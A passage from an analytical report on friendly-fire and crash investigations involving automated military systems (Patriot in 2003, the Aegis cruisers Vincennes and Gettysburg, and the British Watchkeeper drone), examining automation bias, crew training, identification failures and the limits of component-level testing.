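According to this summary, one battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told the battalion's control centre, which also recorded it as a missile. Seconds later, a second battery nearer the front made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading for it. Each report made the operators more confident in the others, and the control centre ordered the launch of two missiles. The summary doesn't explain why anyone mistook a jet for a much faster missile.

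The second report was weaker confirmation than it seemed, because two batteries that use the same classification rules can make the same error. The centre needed independent evidence, such as a track from a different type of radar or a flight plan.

Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, describes a different sequence. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders told batteries to keep their launchers on standby. Patriot could stay in automatic mode but couldn't fire until someone switched a launcher to ready, which gave people time to check the target again. On 2 April, electromagnetic interference between radars produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The tactical director at the battalion's control centre ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only for them to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired.

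The interceptor was a PAC-3, a newer type that carries its own seeker and destroys its target by colliding with it. Hawley thinks the seeker then searched for a ballistic missile that didn't exist and found the F/A-18 by accident. In this account, the track on the screen did not come from the jet, so nobody had mistaken the jet for a missile.

The two accounts need different tests. To check Central Command's version, testers would fly jets past two linked batteries and see whether either battery causes errors in the other. To check Hawley's, they would place radars close enough to interfere with each other and see whether crews understand what happens when a launcher leaves standby in automatic mode. Both tests are worth running, whichever account is correct. The Defense Science Board, which received briefings on the shootdowns, warned that there was often too little data to establish the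 exact causes.

### Nine missiles among 41,000 sorties

The Defense Science Board called Patriot's missile defence in 2003 "a substantial success". Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened their defended areas, and the board counted eight of the engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. Over the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The board put the ratio of friendly flights to enemy missiles at about 4,000 to 1.

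With 41,000 friendly sorties and nine real missiles, even a rare error can produce more false alarms than true ones. Suppose, for illustration, that Patriot has one chance per sortie to label a friendly aircraft as a missile, and that it makes this error once in 1,000 sorties. It would then produce 41,000 × 0.001 = 41 false labels. If it also labelled all nine missiles correctly, 41 of its 50 missile labels, or 82 per cent, would be wrong. An operator who trusted every missile label would usually be mistaken, even though Patriot had classified 99.9 per cent of friendly sorties correctly.

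| Assumed error rate per friendly sortie | False missile labels | Share of all missile labels that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 82% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.1 | 31% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.41 | 4% |

No public source gives the true error rate. Two shootdowns in 41,000 sorties come to about 1 in 20,000, but this leaves out misclassifications that a crew or an IFF reply caught in time. Sorties are also a rough measure of exposure, because some aircraft never came near a battery while others passed several. The Defense Science Board thought there were millions of occasions on which a Patriot might have observed a friendly aircraft. The two shootdowns still made up 18 per cent of the 11 engagements by American Patriots that Hawley counted.

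The same error rate would matter far less in the kind of attack the automatic protocol was designed for. If 100 missiles arrived while ten friendly aircraft were in the air, an assumed error rate of 1 in 1,000 would produce an average of 0.01 false labels, and the crew would do well to trust the system and fire quickly. A test that consists mostly of missiles is therefore weak evidence of how the system will perform among many friendly aircraft. DOT&E made a related point in its report for 2005, calling for simulators that load Patriot battalions with realistic numbers and types of targets, including friendly aircraft.

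An independent check such as IFF should remove most false alarms if it works. If it caught an assumed 99 per cent of the 41 errors in the first example, fewer than one would remain. But the Defense Science Board found that Mode 4 IFF had "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises, and could not understand why nobody had fixed it. Patriot's classification rule also used IFF, so a failed transponder made a false missile label more likely and removed the evidence that could have corrected it.

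### Operators left to supervise

Hawley traces the shootdowns to well before the war. He had studied Patriot since the late 1970s. In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, asked Hawley's laboratory to find out what had made the accidents possible. Vane was worried about crews' "absolute trust in automation" and described their work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

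Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. Its manufacturer, Raytheon, has described this as automation with a "man-in-the-loop (human) override", according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*. Hawley argues that an override is of little use in practice if the crew doesn't know when to use it.

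According to a Raytheon engineer, the logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the early 1970s for defending against nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot worked lower down, where aircraft and missiles were harder to tell apart, and its automatic mode gave operators few points at which to intervene. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it advised against using this mode. But the Scuds of 1991 flew too fast for people to manage every step of an engagement. The Army came home confident in automatic mode, and later shortened crews' training and required less experience of them.

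By then, operators had become supervisors of a machine that made most of the decisions. According to Hawley, this role is harder than it looks, because people can't stay alert for hours when nothing happens, and they lose track of the situation when they aren't controlling it. If something goes wrong, they must understand the machine well enough to overrule it within seconds. Hawley saw the crews' automation bias as something the Army had taught them rather than a personal failing.

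His strongest evidence comes from the test record. Operational tests before the war had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the developers did not fully correct this, and crews' training didn't cover it. The Army assumed that operators would catch the errors, and testers never checked whether they could. Testing the software and the crew separately would not have shown this, because the crew's job was to notice when the software was wrong.

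Hawley also quotes the Army's board of inquiry, whose report is classified. The board criticised training that consisted of "rote drills" and judged Patriot "too lethal" to give to crews with so little preparation. The Army's internal view of the accidents was therefore much closer to Hawley's than Central Command's press release suggests.

But Hawley and the board disagreed about the tactical director in the F/A-18 case. The board recommended a formal reprimand because it thought the director had enough evidence to abort the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this judgement relied on hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do. A Central Command spokeswoman told The Washington Post that "no disciplinary action was warranted". The board's recommendation may have been rejected on review, but neither source explains why no action followed.

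Hawley was not a neutral observer. He says that he warned the Army about automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper, and that a member of the board's team later told him it had "predicted everything". There is no public record of that conversation, but *Research Directions for Humans in Control of Automated Air Defense* (Hawley, 1994) does show that he was working on the problem nine years before the shootdowns. He also criticises his own profession for missing the problem, and concedes that specialists can predict the kinds of error people will make much better than when or how often they will occur.

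Officials have resisted some of Hawley's wider conclusions. American systems of this type must operate under "positive human control", and Hawley reports that decision-makers confidently say they do. He objects that nobody has clearly defined the term, and that in practice it can mean little more than having someone sit at the console. The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more oversight and control of Patriot, as Hawley did in 2004. By 2017, he doubted that people could reliably supervise such a complex system, even with good training. If he is right, adding a human decision will not by itself make a battery safe, and buyers would need to test how often crews correctly overrule the machine.

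Giving people more control can also delay the response to an attack. After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force took away Patriot crews' authority to fire without its permission, even in self-defence. Hawley thought this effectively took Patriot out of the war, because a ballistic missile could arrive before permission did. The restriction was never tested, because Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop. Hawley accepts that crews facing a mass missile attack need a high degree of automation.

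### What changed after 2003

The RAF board made 12 recommendations, including research into how the Tornado's IFF could fail and closer coordination between airspace planners and users. The head of RAF Strike Command added three more, including a check of every aircraft's IFF by a controller after take-off and a cockpit warning for every type of IFF failure. In May 2004, the Ministry of Defence described the recommendations as "currently being implemented", which doesn't show that anyone completed them. Britain could change its own aircraft and procedures, but for Patriot the board could only send its report to the Americans and ask British liaison officers to follow up.

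The US Army wrote new software, Post-Deployment Build 6, to address many of the faults. It also tried out a larger control centre for each battalion, because it had accepted that two people in a van could no longer run an engagement alone. Hawley's team watched crews prepare for the operational test in 2005 and 2006. The crews completed their training events but didn't reach the required standard, and the test produced simulated friendly-fire incidents like the real ones of 2003. The Army's evaluators concluded that existing training didn't prepare operators for the demands of the new software. Yet according to Hawley, these problems were mostly ignored in the request to release the software to units.

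He traces part of the difficulty to how the Pentagon buys weapons. Formal tests come when a design is almost finished, when programmes rarely have the time or money to rethink it. *Machine Failing* (2024) uses the 2003 shootdowns as one of four cases to support a similar theory, that flaws in acquisition and software development contribute to military accidents.

The Army continued to update Patriot. According to DOT&E, the next major build had a user test between May 2012 and January 2013. The Defense Science Board had expected the Army to move fully to a successor, the Medium Extended Air Defense System, by about 2015, but Hawley was still writing about Patriot crews in January 2017. By then, the Army accepted that the system could be wrong and had added checks before firing. Instructors used incidents like those of 2003 to teach trainees how to question a classification. The Air Force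 still held the authority to fire.

However, training was not much longer, and soldiers still moved to other jobs before they had mastered this one. Hawley reported that incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of new software, especially when a test departed from its script and crews faced something they had not practised.

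## The Aegis warship investigations of 1988 and 2024

Aegis is the combat system on US Navy cruisers and destroyers. Its radar and computers track aircraft and missiles around the ship, display them to the crew and guide the ship's own missiles. On 3 July 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. On 22 December 2024, a cruiser of the same class, USS Gettysburg, shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea and nearly hit another. The Aegis of 1988 followed rules written by engineers, and the published accounts of the 2024 shootdown don't mention machine learning.

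Investigators mainly blamed people in both cases. The Vincennes crew misread correct computer data about the aircraft, while the Gettysburg crew believed that several functions for identifying the jets were working when they were faulty.

### What Vincennes recorded and what its crew reported

Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. About seven minutes later, Captain Will Rogers III ordered two missiles launched because he believed an Iranian F-14 fighter was about to attack his ship.

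Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, defended the decision the same day. He said that the aircraft had flown straight at the ship at about 450 knots, and that radar operators had received "electronic indications" of an F-14, the Los Angeles Times (1988) reported. Rear Admiral William Fogarty then led an inquiry, whose report is the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). His findings contradicted Crowe on several points, which the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* lists:

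| | Crowe's first account | Fogarty's findings |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | More than 500 mph | 400 to 475 mph |
| Altitude | 7,000 to 9,000 feet, diving | 10,000 feet, climbing |
| Route | Outside the usual air corridor | Inside it |

Fogarty could check the crew's reports because Aegis had recorded its own data. Speed alone could not have identified the aircraft, since a fighter can also fly at 400 to 475 mph. The change in altitude was more informative, because an airliner that has just taken off climbs, while a jet attacking a ship may well descend.

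The recordings also showed that the airliner had sent only a civilian IFF code, although an operator had reported a military code that the crew associated with F-14s. He had probably left his equipment set to query the area around the airport, so a military aircraft there could have answered.

Fogarty judged that Aegis had worked, since its recordings matched what the airliner had done. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew* reported that the crew had misinterpreted the data on altitude, speed and bearing. Fogarty thought stress might have led them to fit the data to the attack they expected. When some of his findings leaked, Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* described the navy's relief that the controversial Aegis system had escaped blame.

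### The argument over the displays

Accurate recordings show that the radar and tracking software worked, but not that a crew under fire could use the results. The large screens in Vincennes' combat information centre, the room from which the crew directed the fighting, did not show altitude. To tell whether an aircraft was climbing, someone had to read its altitude from a small display, remember the number, read it again and compare the two. In this report's terms, the failure was partly in the interface.

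Frank Carlucci, the Secretary of Defense, seems to have accepted some of this argument. He announced that the navy would modify the displays that showed critical information about approaching targets, and that Aegis operators would undergo psychological testing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. If the navy needed to change the displays, the claim that the equipment worked can't have been the whole explanation. Carlucci also said that the crew's mistakes did not amount to negligence.

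Later writers also pointed to the data link between ships. Vincennes and a nearby frigate, USS Sides, had each given the airliner a track number. When their computers matched both tracks to the same aircraft, they kept the number from Sides. The old Vincennes number was then assigned to an American attack aircraft far away. Anyone on Vincennes who looked up the old number would have seen data for the wrong aircraft, which may explain a report that the target was descending. This is still a hypothesis, but it shows how a crew could receive false information even when both ships were tracking an aircraft accurately.

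Critics also questioned the inquiry's independence. Fogarty served on the staff of Central Command, which directed US forces in the Gulf. Crowe, who had publicly defended the crew on the first day, then reviewed the report and signed one of its endorsements. The U.S. Department of Defense approved Fogarty's conclusions "as modified by the subsequent endorsers" and had an administrative censure withdrawn, according to memoranda it released with the report.

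In the 1992 Newsweek investigation *Sea of Lies*, John Barry and Roger Charles accused the navy of hiding that Vincennes had been in Iranian waters when it fired. Crowe acknowledged the ship's position the same year. David Carlson, who had commanded Sides, blamed Rogers' aggressiveness. These objections mainly concern why Vincennes was in a gun battle and whether anyone deserved punishment. They give little reason to doubt the recorded speed and altitude, which contradicted the navy's first account.

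### The night Gettysburg fired

In December 2024, Gettysburg was the air-defence commander for the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman's strike group, which was fighting Houthi forces from Yemen. The navy's command investigation is 152 pages long, and Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) gives the most detailed timeline drawn from it, in Greenwich time.

The carrier launched strikes on Yemen at about 5 p.m. on 21 December. Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share positions and identities, failed at about 6 p.m. and stayed down until just after 9 p.m. The Houthis responded sooner than the Americans expected, so commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to defend the ships. The reassignment surprised Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, who called his superiors to voice concern. In all, the group shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones, a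 US official told The War Zone (*F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*).

The jets then began to return to the carrier. On Gettysburg, a new watch was taking over, and the crew had to reduce the main radar's coverage while a helicopter landed. Observers on the cruiser thought every friendly aircraft had already landed. Two F/A-18s appeared on the ship's screens as "unknown", and the crew took them for cruise missiles.

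At 2:25 a.m. local time, Gettysburg fired at the first jet, which had been refuelling other aircraft. Its two aviators saw the missile turn towards them and ejected before it hit. About a minute later, the ship fired at the second jet. The pilot accelerated, and the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the jet, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The crew also targeted a third friendly aircraft but did not fire.

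People elsewhere in the strike group could see that something was wrong. At 11:25, the group's legal officer noticed friendly symbols on a track that others had labelled a missile. Someone then said over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." Yet for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement, the battle watch captain, who was monitoring the fight for the strike group, gave no order to hold or cease fire. The War Zone reports that calls to cease fire went unheard or ignored. Both accounts can be true if the calls came from other people.

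Secondary accounts disagree even on the time of the launch. The War Zone puts it shortly before 2 a.m. local time, while Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025) gives the Greenwich time but labels it local.

### Faults that the crew did not know about

Investigators found problems with most of the crew's ways of recognising the jets. The table draws on The War Zone, Air Force Times and The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025).

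| Source of identification | Condition on the night |
|---|---|
| IFF | Recurring faults, including old replies that stayed on screen and missing replies in Mode 5, an encrypted military code |
| Link 16 | Repeated losses in the preceding days and hours, including the three-hour failure |
| Gettysburg's main radar | Reduced coverage until shortly before the ship fired |
| Radar aircraft overhead | Radar problems |
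| Plan for the jets' return | Not fully approved or sent to every unit, and poorly understood on Gettysburg |

The navy had known of some of these problems for months. Early in the deployment, it identified "significant degradation" in Gettysburg's main system for working with other units, according to Business Insider. Several crew members told investigators that IFF often failed. But information about the faults did not pass properly up the chain of command, and the people on watch when the ship fired did not know that IFF wasn't working.

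Nobody has published a reliable failure rate. Defense-Aerospace gives an average of 11 breakdowns a day in the ship's identification systems but doesn't identify the account behind the figure. The rate alone would not be enough to judge reliability, because 11 two-second faults are very different from 11 that last an hour.

The Aviationist also writes that "no mechanical failures contributed to the event", although the same article describes malfunctions in IFF and in the other aircraft's radar. The phrase may refer only to mechanical parts, not software and electronics, but a reader who saw only that sentence would wrongly conclude that the equipment had worked.

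Months before the navy released its report, Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who had commanded three Aegis cruisers, gave a more detailed explanation in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, relying on unnamed sources. According to Eyer, Aegis automatically queries a target before launching a missile and will not fire if it receives a valid Mode 5 reply. This safeguard works only if the IFF equipment passes the reply to the software that controls the engagement.

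Eyer thought that messages were getting stuck in this software, including Mode 5 replies, the positions that aircraft send over Link 16, and reports from operators who recognise an aircraft by its radar emissions. He wrote that one operator had identified the jet this way and pressed a button to report it, but that the message never got through. He also claimed that the navy had delivered the software with faults it had not disclosed to the ship.

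The investigation supports part of his account, since its list of deficiencies includes IFF and the Link 16 position reports. Press coverage of the report doesn't confirm the stuck button message or the undisclosed faults. Both are worth checking, because a safeguard that blocks a launch only when a reply arrives can't protect an aircraft whose reply is lost inside the ship.

### Facts, opinions and redactions

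Command investigators separate findings of fact from opinions, but news reports often combine them. The launch times, the Link 16 failure and the absence of a cease-fire order are findings of fact. The investigators' best-known conclusion, that Hodges' decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent", is an opinion.

Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* also quotes the investigators' opinion that people across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown. The five minutes that passed without an order support that opinion. However, the investigators assembled the "totality of information" in hindsight, and it included knowledge that nobody had brought together on the night. They acknowledged that earlier decisions, some beyond Hodges' control, had constrained him.

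The evidence on fatigue is weaker. Investigators thought that "physiological and psychological factors" might have impaired the watch team, and Business Insider reports that fatigue may have played a role. A separate investigation found more firmly that tired sailors cut corners, but it concerned a jet that Truman lost in May 2025 when an arresting cable failed. That finding shows that the strike group had a fatigue problem, but doesn't establish that tiredness affected anyone's judgement on Gettysburg five months earlier.

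The Gettysburg report was the most heavily redacted of the four the navy released together, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025). The navy removed names and punishments, and Air Force Times found that many of the conclusions were missing too. A senior officer told reporters he felt no "obligation to publish those results to the world".

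Outsiders therefore can't tell how much responsibility the navy assigned beyond the ship. It isn't even clear whether the navy fired Hodges. Air Force Times says the navy relieved him in January 2025, but Eyer says he was not fired. The navy also uses "relieve" for an ordinary handover of command.

### Parts that passed and a force that nobody tested

Gettysburg finished a nine-year modernisation in June 2024, three months before it deployed, according to California Insider's *Cruiser Crew Using New Systems for First Time Likely Launched Friendly Fire*. During 2024, the ship also intercepted a target with a missile using its updated combat software, according to a statement quoted by the opinion site Liberty Nation in *US Navy Shooting Down Own Fighter Points to Larger Problem*. A successful intercept shows that a ship can detect, track and hit a target, but not that its crew would recognise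 a friendly jet returning from a raid when the ship has IFF faults.

Investigators wrote that the sailors had trained and certified in "forceful backup", the navy's term for speaking up, and if necessary intervening, when a colleague or superior is making a mistake. Eyer, again citing unnamed sources, claimed the ship had met the certification standard with a performance that would once have counted as a failure.

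The strike group had little opportunity to test the ship, aircraft, network and staff together. The navy cut a planned ten-day exercise for the whole group to two days because it was short of refuelling ships. Gettysburg and Truman were then apart for nearly 60 per cent of their time at sea. Gettysburg operated with the group on only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown. It returned to the Red Sea on 18 December and took no part in planning the strikes that took place three days later.

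The eight lost days of training might also have served as a test. One strike group official told investigators, "We never got the chance to say 'that does not work'". Even ten days might not have exposed the problem if every system had worked during the exercise or if no jets had returned during a simulated attack. The exercise would have needed faults in IFF and Link 16, a change of watch and a helicopter landing at about the same time.

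Testing systems separately can also make the group look safer than it is. Suppose a ship has five ways to identify a friendly jet, and each is unavailable 10 per cent of the time. If the failures are independent, all five will be unavailable together 0.1^5 of the time, or once in 100,000 occasions. Now suppose three of them send their information through the same software, which fails 10 per cent of the time. The software and the other two methods will fail together 0.1^3 of the time, or once in 1,000 occasions. The risk is at least a hundred times higher, although a tester who examined each method alone might report the same 10 per cent for all five in both cases.

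These numbers are invented, but Eyer describes this kind of shared point of failure. The investigators' findings point to a second, the watch team's belief that Link 16 and IFF were working, which affected how they interpreted everything else on their screens.

The problem extended to the headquarters responsible for judging the combined risk. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who commanded the fleet, wrote in his endorsement that he had "failed to effectively assess the total risk" from the strike group's equipment and lack of practice. His admission is fairly strong evidence that the failure extended beyond one crew, because he had more to gain from blaming the ship.

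### The case for blaming training and command

The navy's public explanation, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the shootdown to a lack of joint training, forceful backup on the cruiser and cohesion across the strike group. It contains almost nothing about equipment.

Good evidence supports this reading. More than 30 American warships took part in the same campaign, and a navy officer told The War Zone that the problem linking IFF to other systems existed "across the board". Yet Business Insider called the Gettysburg case the campaign's most serious friendly-fire incident. If the fault had been enough to cause a shootdown, other ships with the same fault should have shot down friendly aircraft too. The known faults also gave commanders a reason to require extra checks before anyone fired, and investigators thought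 Hodges had been able to understand and reduce the risk.

The 1988 case allows a similar comparison because the crew of Sides tracked the same airliner. Carlson did not consider it a threat. He had access to much the same information, but he wasn't fighting gunboats and didn't believe his ship was the target.

But the number of ships is a poor measure of how often crews could have made this mistake. Gettysburg was defending a carrier during an attack while the carrier's aircraft were returning. A destroyer that met drones far from any carrier had few chances to mistake a returning jet for a missile. Nobody has published how often other ships faced Gettysburg's situation. A German warship made a similar error in February 2024, when it fired at an American MQ-9 drone and missed because of a radar fault, according to Business Insider.

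Training can compensate for a fault only if the crew knows about it. The watch team could have treated an unidentified track with more suspicion if someone had told them that IFF was failing. Better training might have led the previous watch to pass this on, and a clear warning on the display might have made that unnecessary. The evidence supports both remedies but doesn't show that either would have been enough.

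The stronger conclusion is that Gettysburg fired when other ships did not because of its training and command, and that the faults left its crew dependent on people noticing the mistake. Breaking Defense reports that investigators criticised the crew for relying too heavily on the ship's technology, much as the Patriot crews had in 2003. This was automation bias, but the crew had not received the information they needed to judge how far to trust the technology.

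A general instruction to trust Aegis less would have helped on Gettysburg but done harm on Vincennes, where the captain needed to rely more on the altitude Aegis recorded and less on what his crew told him. Crews need to know which functions are working at a given moment, and testers need to check whether crews can tell.

### What the navy says it changed

Officials told The War Zone that the navy has spent more than $55 million since the shootdown on correcting deficiencies in Aegis, and that its surface-warfare training organisation has started 15 initiatives. They said the navy was applying a software fix for the IFF problem across the fleet, but that the wider work was still in progress. The navy also set up an Office of Warfighting Advantage to put lessons from accidents into training. Rear Admiral Kavon Hakimzadeh, who oversaw the investigation, recommended sending the report to dozens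 of units.

The software spending is the clearest sign that the navy considers equipment part of the problem, whatever its press release emphasises. The spending and initiatives show effort, but the navy has not published a test showing that crews now recognise returning jets more reliably, or that they notice when IFF stops working. The senior official who briefed reporters said he couldn't promise the navy had addressed "every single thing that can happen".

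The navy also wants to deliver fixes faster. In April 2026, Rear Admiral Thomas Dickinson, who runs its combat-system programmes, said that automated testing and virtual copies of ships' systems were helping his office decide when an update was ready for a ship already at sea (Taylor, 2026, *War on Iran gives U.S. Navy real-time view of combat system performance*). Faster updates would shorten the time crews spend with a known fault, but would also give a strike group less time to practise with each version. Tests on a virtual copy of one ship also can't show whether a tired watch team will hear a warning from the carrier.

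## Repeated crashes of one uncrewed aircraft: the British Watchkeeper reports

The British Army uses Watchkeeper, an uncrewed aircraft, to watch the ground by camera and radar. It has a wingspan of about 11 metres and weighs up to 500 kilograms, and its onboard computer can control takeoff, flight and landing. Crews choose waypoints on a map instead of steering, according to The Register's *Two drones, two crashes in two months* (2017). The software follows rules that engineers wrote, and the published description of the flight computer mentions no machine learning.

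Thales, the main contractor, won the development contract in 2005. The Israeli company Elbit Systems supplied the aircraft design, and a joint venture between the two, UAV Tactical Systems, provided maintenance staff and some of the test-flight crews. Eight Watchkeepers crashed between 2014 and 2022. Britain has published inquiries into several of these crashes, so readers can check whether a cause found in one accident turned up again in the next.

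| Date | Aircraft | Phase and place | Software, crew and cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 October 2014 | WK031 | Landing, West Wales Airport | Crew engaged Master Override without knowing its effect if a laser altimeter failed |
| 2 November 2015 | WK006 | Landing, Boscombe Down | Crew engaged Master Override and did not know what messages on their screens meant |
| 3 February 2017 | WK042 | De-icing trial, Cardigan Bay | Crew apparently had difficulty understanding the system in the final stages |
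| 24 March 2017 | WK043 | 20 minutes after take-off, Cardigan Bay | Control passed to a backup computer that was still in standby |
| 13 June 2018 | WK050 | Attempted landing, West Wales Airport | Separate non-statutory inquiry |
| October 2020 | WK044 | Landing, Cyprus | Aircraft lost power and its radio link, tried to land itself and left the runway when its steering failed |
| 29 May 2022 | – | Sea off Cyprus | Engine failed, and the aircraft flew itself to a preset recovery point at sea |
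| 10 November 2022 | WK036 | Exercise, New Mexico | – |

The entries for the first four crashes come from a comparison in the Defence Safety Authority's *Loss of Watchkeeper (WK043) Unmanned Air Vehicle over Cardigan Bay* (2019). A footnote in that report swaps the 2014 and 2015 crashes, and Janes dates the WK050 crash to 2017, so anyone tracking the series has to check each crash against its own report. The series may also be incomplete, because Britain does not publish every service inquiry, and the Defence Safety Authority closes some by reporting to ministers instead.

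### The same override, a year apart

Watchkeeper lands using a radar and a beacon beside the runway, and laser altimeters measure its height. During the landing of WK031 in 2014, the crew selected a control called Master Override without knowing what effect it would have if one or more of the altimeters failed. Their training notes left out part of what the control did, although other documents described it.

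A year later, at another airfield, the crew of WK006 also engaged Master Override during a landing, and the aircraft crashed. This second crash points to the training notes and the design of the control, and makes one crew's bad decision a much weaker explanation than it might have seemed from the report on WK031 alone.

After the second crash, the head of the Defence Safety Authority said that people should no longer consider Watchkeeper an all-weather aircraft, according to Shephard Media's *Watchkeeper all-weather capability ‘not true’*, which attributes both crashes to bad weather and software flaws. Thales and the Army had both described the aircraft as all-weather, so crews were entitled to expect it to cope with bad weather. By that standard, a crash in bad weather was a reliability failure. Withdrawing the claim changed what crews could expect but did not improve the aircraft.

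### A backup computer left in standby

On 24 March 2017, two Royal Artillery pilots were training on a new version of Watchkeeper with civilian instructors at West Wales Airport. A technician ran the pre-flight tests and radioed that the final screen showed two fault codes, 644 and 649. One pilot answered "Roger", and an instructor said the codes were normal. The aircraft, WK043, took off at 10.36.

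From 10.47, the crew received about 21 alerts in nine minutes, many of them about the engine. The engine speed on their screens jumped between zero and more than 11,000 revolutions per minute, a speed the engine could not reach. The crew suspected an engine fault and sent the aircraft out to sea, away from people. At 10.55, control switched from the main flight computer to the backup. Within about a minute, WK043 had rolled and spiralled towards the water. Nobody was hurt.

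The two flight computers are identical and receive the same sensor data, but only one moves the controls at a time. A monitoring circuit checks a regular signal from each and switches to the backup if the main computer fails. The signal shows that a computer is running, but not which flight mode it is in. Both computers start in standby, a mode for use on the ground, and leave it only when they receive a take-off command from the control station.

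The command can reach each computer over two data links. Code 644 meant that the backup had no connection to one link, and code 649 meant the same for the other. The command still arrived if only one code appeared, but if both did, the backup stayed in standby for the whole flight.

When the backup took over, it therefore sent no commands to keep the aircraft level. It used the settings for a parked aircraft, with the engine idling and the control surfaces in neutral. The software could not change mode without a command, even though the height data showed that the aircraft was airborne. Recordings from an earlier flight of WK043 show both computers registering the same changes in altitude while the backup remained in standby, so faulty height data was not the cause.

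Watchkeeper also had a third layer of protection, meant to keep the aircraft flying straight and level if both computers failed. It did not start, because the monitor detected that the backup was running. To expose the fault, engineers needed to simulate a flight with both links to the backup missing, then switch off the main computer. Testing each computer separately would not have revealed it.

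The Defence Safety Authority's panel was certain that the backup was in standby, because the aircraft had transmitted the backup's mode to the ground. It was less sure why the main computer failed, since nobody recovered it from the sea. The panel ruled out the four conditions in which the designers had intended a switch. It concluded that a fuse or capacitor had failed "on the balance of probabilities", its term for a probability above 50 per cent. Earlier inspections had found an open circuit in 5 of 40 failed computers. The panel did not explain the erratic engine readings.

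### Twenty-five flights without a working backup

The most useful evidence came from flights that ended safely. Watchkeepers had made 96 flights at West Wales Airport between January 2015 and the crash, and investigators had full data for 80 of them. At least one of the two codes appeared on 39 of the 80. On 25 of the 80, nearly a third, the backup stayed in standby and was therefore unusable. WK043 had shown both codes on 11 flights in the six weeks before the flight on which it crashed.

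This greatly reduces the protection a second computer is meant to give. Suppose, for illustration, that each computer fails independently on one flight in 1,000. Both would then fail on one flight in a million. But if the backup is unavailable on 31 per cent of flights, the figure from the flight data, the aircraft would have no working computer on about one flight in 3,200.

Anyone who had compared the modes of the two computers after an ordinary flight could have found the problem two years earlier, without wreckage or a witness. The panel recommended that Thales start analysing data after flights, to catch faults that don't trigger an alert in the air.

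### How the codes became normal

Maintenance staff first reported code 644 in March 2013. Under a new procedure added to the electronic maintenance manual that August, technicians were to replace two components if the codes persisted. But in June 2014, the manufacturer replied to the original report that it was acceptable to ignore either code. It did not say whether it was safe to ignore both together.

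Nobody added this advice to the manual, and the panel found no evidence that staff at West Wales knew of the replacement procedure. When operators asked about the codes in 2016, engineers sent them the 2014 advice again. Instructors then passed it on by word of mouth.

New software for the test equipment came out in July 2015. Both codes appeared on three flights at West Wales in September, but Thales closed the problem report in December, noting that the fault had not appeared in trials. The inquiry's timeline doesn't show whether the September flights used the new software, so they don't prove that the correction failed, but they were a good reason to keep the report open.

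On the day of the crash, the technician believed that the crew had a list of acceptable codes, and the crew believed that these codes were acceptable. Neither thought they were taking responsibility for the decision to fly. An Army launch commander wanted to stop the take-off because the engine sounded unusually high, but a civilian supervisor overruled the commander. The commander was the only person who objected, and was probably worried about the wrong part of the aircraft, because the flight data later showed no physical fault in the engine.

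### Recurring causes and late reports

The panel compared WK043 with the three earlier losses and found no significant technical similarity. In all four cases, however, crews and engineers knew too little about how the aircraft worked or what its alerts meant.

That finding could apply to almost any accident in which automation surprises its operators. The details of WK031 and WK043 support a narrower finding, that the information existed but was in a document that the people who needed it did not use. More classroom hours would not correct this unless someone also put the information in the right manual.

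Lieutenant General Richard Felton, who headed the Defence Safety Authority, wrote that Watchkeeper's manufacturer, Thales, and its buyer, the Ministry of Defence, also had "an incomplete level of detailed technical understanding" of the aircraft, Janes reported. He criticised both for making too little use of simulation and flight data. Thales's incomplete understanding matters for WK043 because the crew's mistaken confidence came from the company's advice.

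Certification had not revealed the problem. The Military Aviation Authority confirmed the design's airworthiness in September 2013, six months after the first report of code 644. The flight computer's software met the second-highest of four safety levels. But the panel observed that the safety case relied on the ratings of individual components, with little evidence that anyone understood how they interacted. For example, the backup could meet its rating but still be useless in flight if no command reached it.

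Simulator training concentrated on emergency drills and responses to alerts. The panel wanted crews to practise more unusual situations, though it found that nothing WK043's crew could have done after take-off would have saved the aircraft.

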